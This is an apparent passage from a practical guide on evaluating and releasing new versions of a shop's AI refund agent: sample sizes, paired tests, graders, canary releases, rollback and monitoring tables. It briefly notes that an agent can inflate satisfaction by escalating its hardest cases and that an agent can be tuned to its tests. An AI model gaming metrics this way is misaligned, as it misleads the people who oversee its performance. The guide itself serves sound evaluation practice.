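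The researchers also tested a new instruction meant to stop the assistant from asking unnecessary questions. On 288 user questions, an assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 asked for clarification 145 times at first and 128 times when they reran it unchanged. With the new instruction, it asked 101 times, so the fairer estimate of the reduction is 27, compared with the rerun, rather than 44. The assistant also failed to ask a necessary question nine times, up from four in the unchanged rerun, which a test that counted only needless questions would have missed.

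All the data came from one site, and about two-thirds of the reference answers had a label from only one expert. The tests were also offline, so they don't show whether the centre's users got better answers. The study is good evidence that experts' reasons can lead to measurable improvements, and that many sensible-looking changes don't work.

### How many decisions the shop has to review

Suppose the shop hopes that the new version has cut its overall error rate from 8% to 5%. The number of reviewed decisions it needs from each version is roughly:

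*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.08 and *p*₂ is 0.05. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions were equally good, the test would show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is about 1,060 decisions, or 106 reviewer hours, per version.

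That assumes reviewers spot every error. If they caught only 70%, the error rate they measured would fall from 5.6% to 3.5%, and the shop would need about 1,540 decisions per version.

The five reviewers have about ten idle hours a day between them, and the daily random sample already uses four. At the remaining six hours a day, the 212 hours of testing would take seven weeks. The idle time also keeps the queue short. Filling all of it with test cases would raise the mean wait from 3.3 minutes to six, even if reviewers opened a test case only when no customer was waiting. Customers who arrived later would still have to wait for a reviewer to finish the case she had open.

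The best way to reduce reviewers' work is to run both versions of the agent on the same past requests. When both pay a refund or both refuse it, they are both right or both wrong, so that request doesn't affect the comparison. Reviewers have to judge only the requests where the versions disagree.

Suppose the new version corrects 4% of decisions and gets another 1% wrong that the old version got right. Jarmak recommends McNemar's test for comparing paired results like these. It uses the number of times each version was right when the other was wrong. The shop would need about 430 requests to detect the improvement, and the versions would disagree on about 22 of them. If chance variation between runs added disagreements on another 4% of requests, split evenly between the versions, the shop would need about 780 requests and would have to review about 70 disagreements.

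The reviewer should see both decisions without knowing which version made each, so that she has to choose between them instead of simply approving one. Both versions must also start from the same records, because the comparison is unfair if the new one uses an order that the warehouse has since updated. The method measures only the difference between the versions, so the shop still needs its random sample to find errors that both make.

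An automated grader can also reduce the number of human verdicts needed, if people check a random part of its work. With the grader described earlier and prediction-powered inference, testing each version on a separate sample would take about 650 human verdicts per version instead of 1,060. The same verdicts would show whether the grader still works on the new version.

A test aimed at one type of error needs the fewest cases because the expected change is much larger. Suppose the old version misses 40% of the faults that customers report in late returns, and the shop expects the new one to miss 10%. About 30 such cases per version would be enough.

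| Test | Human reviews in total | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random samples | 2,120 | 212 |
| Separate samples with an automated grader | 1,300 | 130 |
| Same 780 requests, reviewing only disagreements | 70 | 7 |
| Late returns with a reported fault only | 60 | 6 |

The last test can't show whether the new version makes other mistakes, so the shop should add controls, which are requests the agent should refuse. If the agent correctly refuses all 150 controls, the true rate of wrong refunds could still be as high as 2% (roughly three divided by the number of cases). If the shop gets 150 such requests a day, that would mean up to three wrong refunds a day, far fewer than the mistakes the change should fix.

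### Releasing to a few customers first

Testing a change on past requests won't catch every problem. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made Claude Code worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. This was one of three faults that affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changes to the prompt. In a collection of 50 tasks, a 3% drop is only one or two tasks. The shop should therefore release one change at a time and keep monitoring the agent after each release.

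*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how one company replaced a conversational assistant in stages. The new system first processed requests while the old one kept answering users. It then answered a small share of requests, with an immediate fallback to the old system, before the company expanded it by region and language. In the first stage, the shop could compare the new version's decisions with the old version's on live requests, with the new version's payments switched off.

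In a staged release, the group that gets the new version first is often called a canary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving the canary 5 to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At 5%, the shop's canary would include 200 decisions in two working days. The old version would make about 16 errors in 200 decisions, but anything from nine to 24 would be normal, so ten errors from the new version wouldn't prove that it was better.

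A canary's main purpose is to limit the damage from a serious fault. The rule that refunded every late return would cost $12,000 a day if the shop applied it to everyone, but about $600 a day in a 5% canary. Reviewers who checked the canary's late returns would probably notice the fault on the first day.

The shop should assign customers to versions at random and run both versions over the same days. If it compared this week's canary with last week's results, a sale or a courier strike could cause the difference. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the mix of cases can shift even during the comparison, so the shop should also compare the two versions on similar types of request.

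Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million customers, released new versions of its card-delivery support agent this way. It launched each of ten variants at 1% of traffic before expanding it, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). Variants that did better in offline tests also tended to satisfy customers more. The best raised a customer-satisfaction score by 37 points, and the share of customers who got help without a person rose by 29 points. But the original agent could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer, while later ones could also track and replace cards, so most of the gain may have come from these new abilities rather than from careful testing.

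Gupta and colleagues also note that an agent can raise customer satisfaction by passing its hardest cases to people. The shop should therefore look at satisfaction and the escalation rate together.

### Keeping a way back

Before the release, the shop should decide what would make it withdraw the new version, and who can withdraw it without a meeting. It might do so after any payment to an unverified customer, or after five wrong refunds on late returns. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also suggests watching for unusual patterns of tool calls, which a program can detect before anyone has reviewed a case.

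Returning to the old version of an agent requires a complete copy of it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's release can include its prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies. If the shop restored the old instructions but kept a new, higher limit for unreviewed refunds, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested. The shop also has to remove any notes that the new version added to a shared memory.

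Restoring the old version doesn't recover money or withdraw letters already sent, as Lonkar also warns. The shop should record which version made each decision so that reviewers can find the affected customers. Reviewers should start with wrongly refused customers, since the shop can still pay them.

These steps delay the fix. If a day of testing and two days of canary kept most customers on the old version for three more days, the overlooked faults would cost about $1,350, which is worth paying to avoid even one day of the $12,000 mistake. A shorter test would be enough for a change that reviewers can undo easily, such as the wording of a greeting.

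### How a new version disturbs the review loop

Even a successful release can make the shop's other tools less accurate. The risk score is based on the old version's mistakes, so it may still rate cases involving faulty coats as risky after the agent has learned to handle them, and give low scores to cases with a new kind of mistake. The shop should keep reviewing a random sample and use the new verdicts to recalculate the score and its threshold. It also has to recheck the automated grader, whose error rates may have changed.

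A better agent can make cases wait longer for review. Once the shop stops escalating cases that the new version handles well, those it still escalates will be harder on average. If 35 cases an hour arrived instead of 40, but each took seven minutes to review instead of six, the mean wait would rise from 3.3 minutes to 4.5.

Reviewers may also trust the new version too soon, especially if someone has told them that it fixes the old problems. They would then overturn fewer decisions even if the agent made as many errors as before, so the shop shouldn't reduce review until tests with planted errors show that reviewers' catch rate hasn't fallen. During the canary, the review screen should hide which version made each decision.

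### What to measure

A small shop can monitor the whole loop with six sets of figures.

| Measure | Warning pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate and share of verdicts that arrive in time | More escalations and more late verdicts | The agent escalates too often for the number of reviewers |
| Overturn rate and catch rate on planted errors | Both fall | Reviewers are checking less carefully |
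| Error rate in the random sample of unescalated decisions | It rises while the overturn rate stays the same | The selection rules miss a new kind of error |
| Grader's catch rate and false-flag rate on new human verdicts | Either changes after a release | The grader is out of date |
| Learning delay and repeats of corrected errors | Verdicts arrive quickly but the same corrections keep coming | Nobody is changing the agent, or the changes don't work |
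| Results on reserved cases and live decisions | Test results improve but live decisions don't | The tests no longer resemble real requests, or somebody has tuned the agent to them |

The shop should record these by agent version and type of request, because an improvement in shoe returns can hide a decline in coats. It should also allow for chance. A week's random sample has 200 decisions and would normally contain seven or eight errors. Twelve or more would turn up about one week in 13 even if nothing had changed, so a manager who investigated every such week would often find nothing wrong. Fifteen or more would turn up only about one week in 100, so 15 is a better threshold for an investigation.
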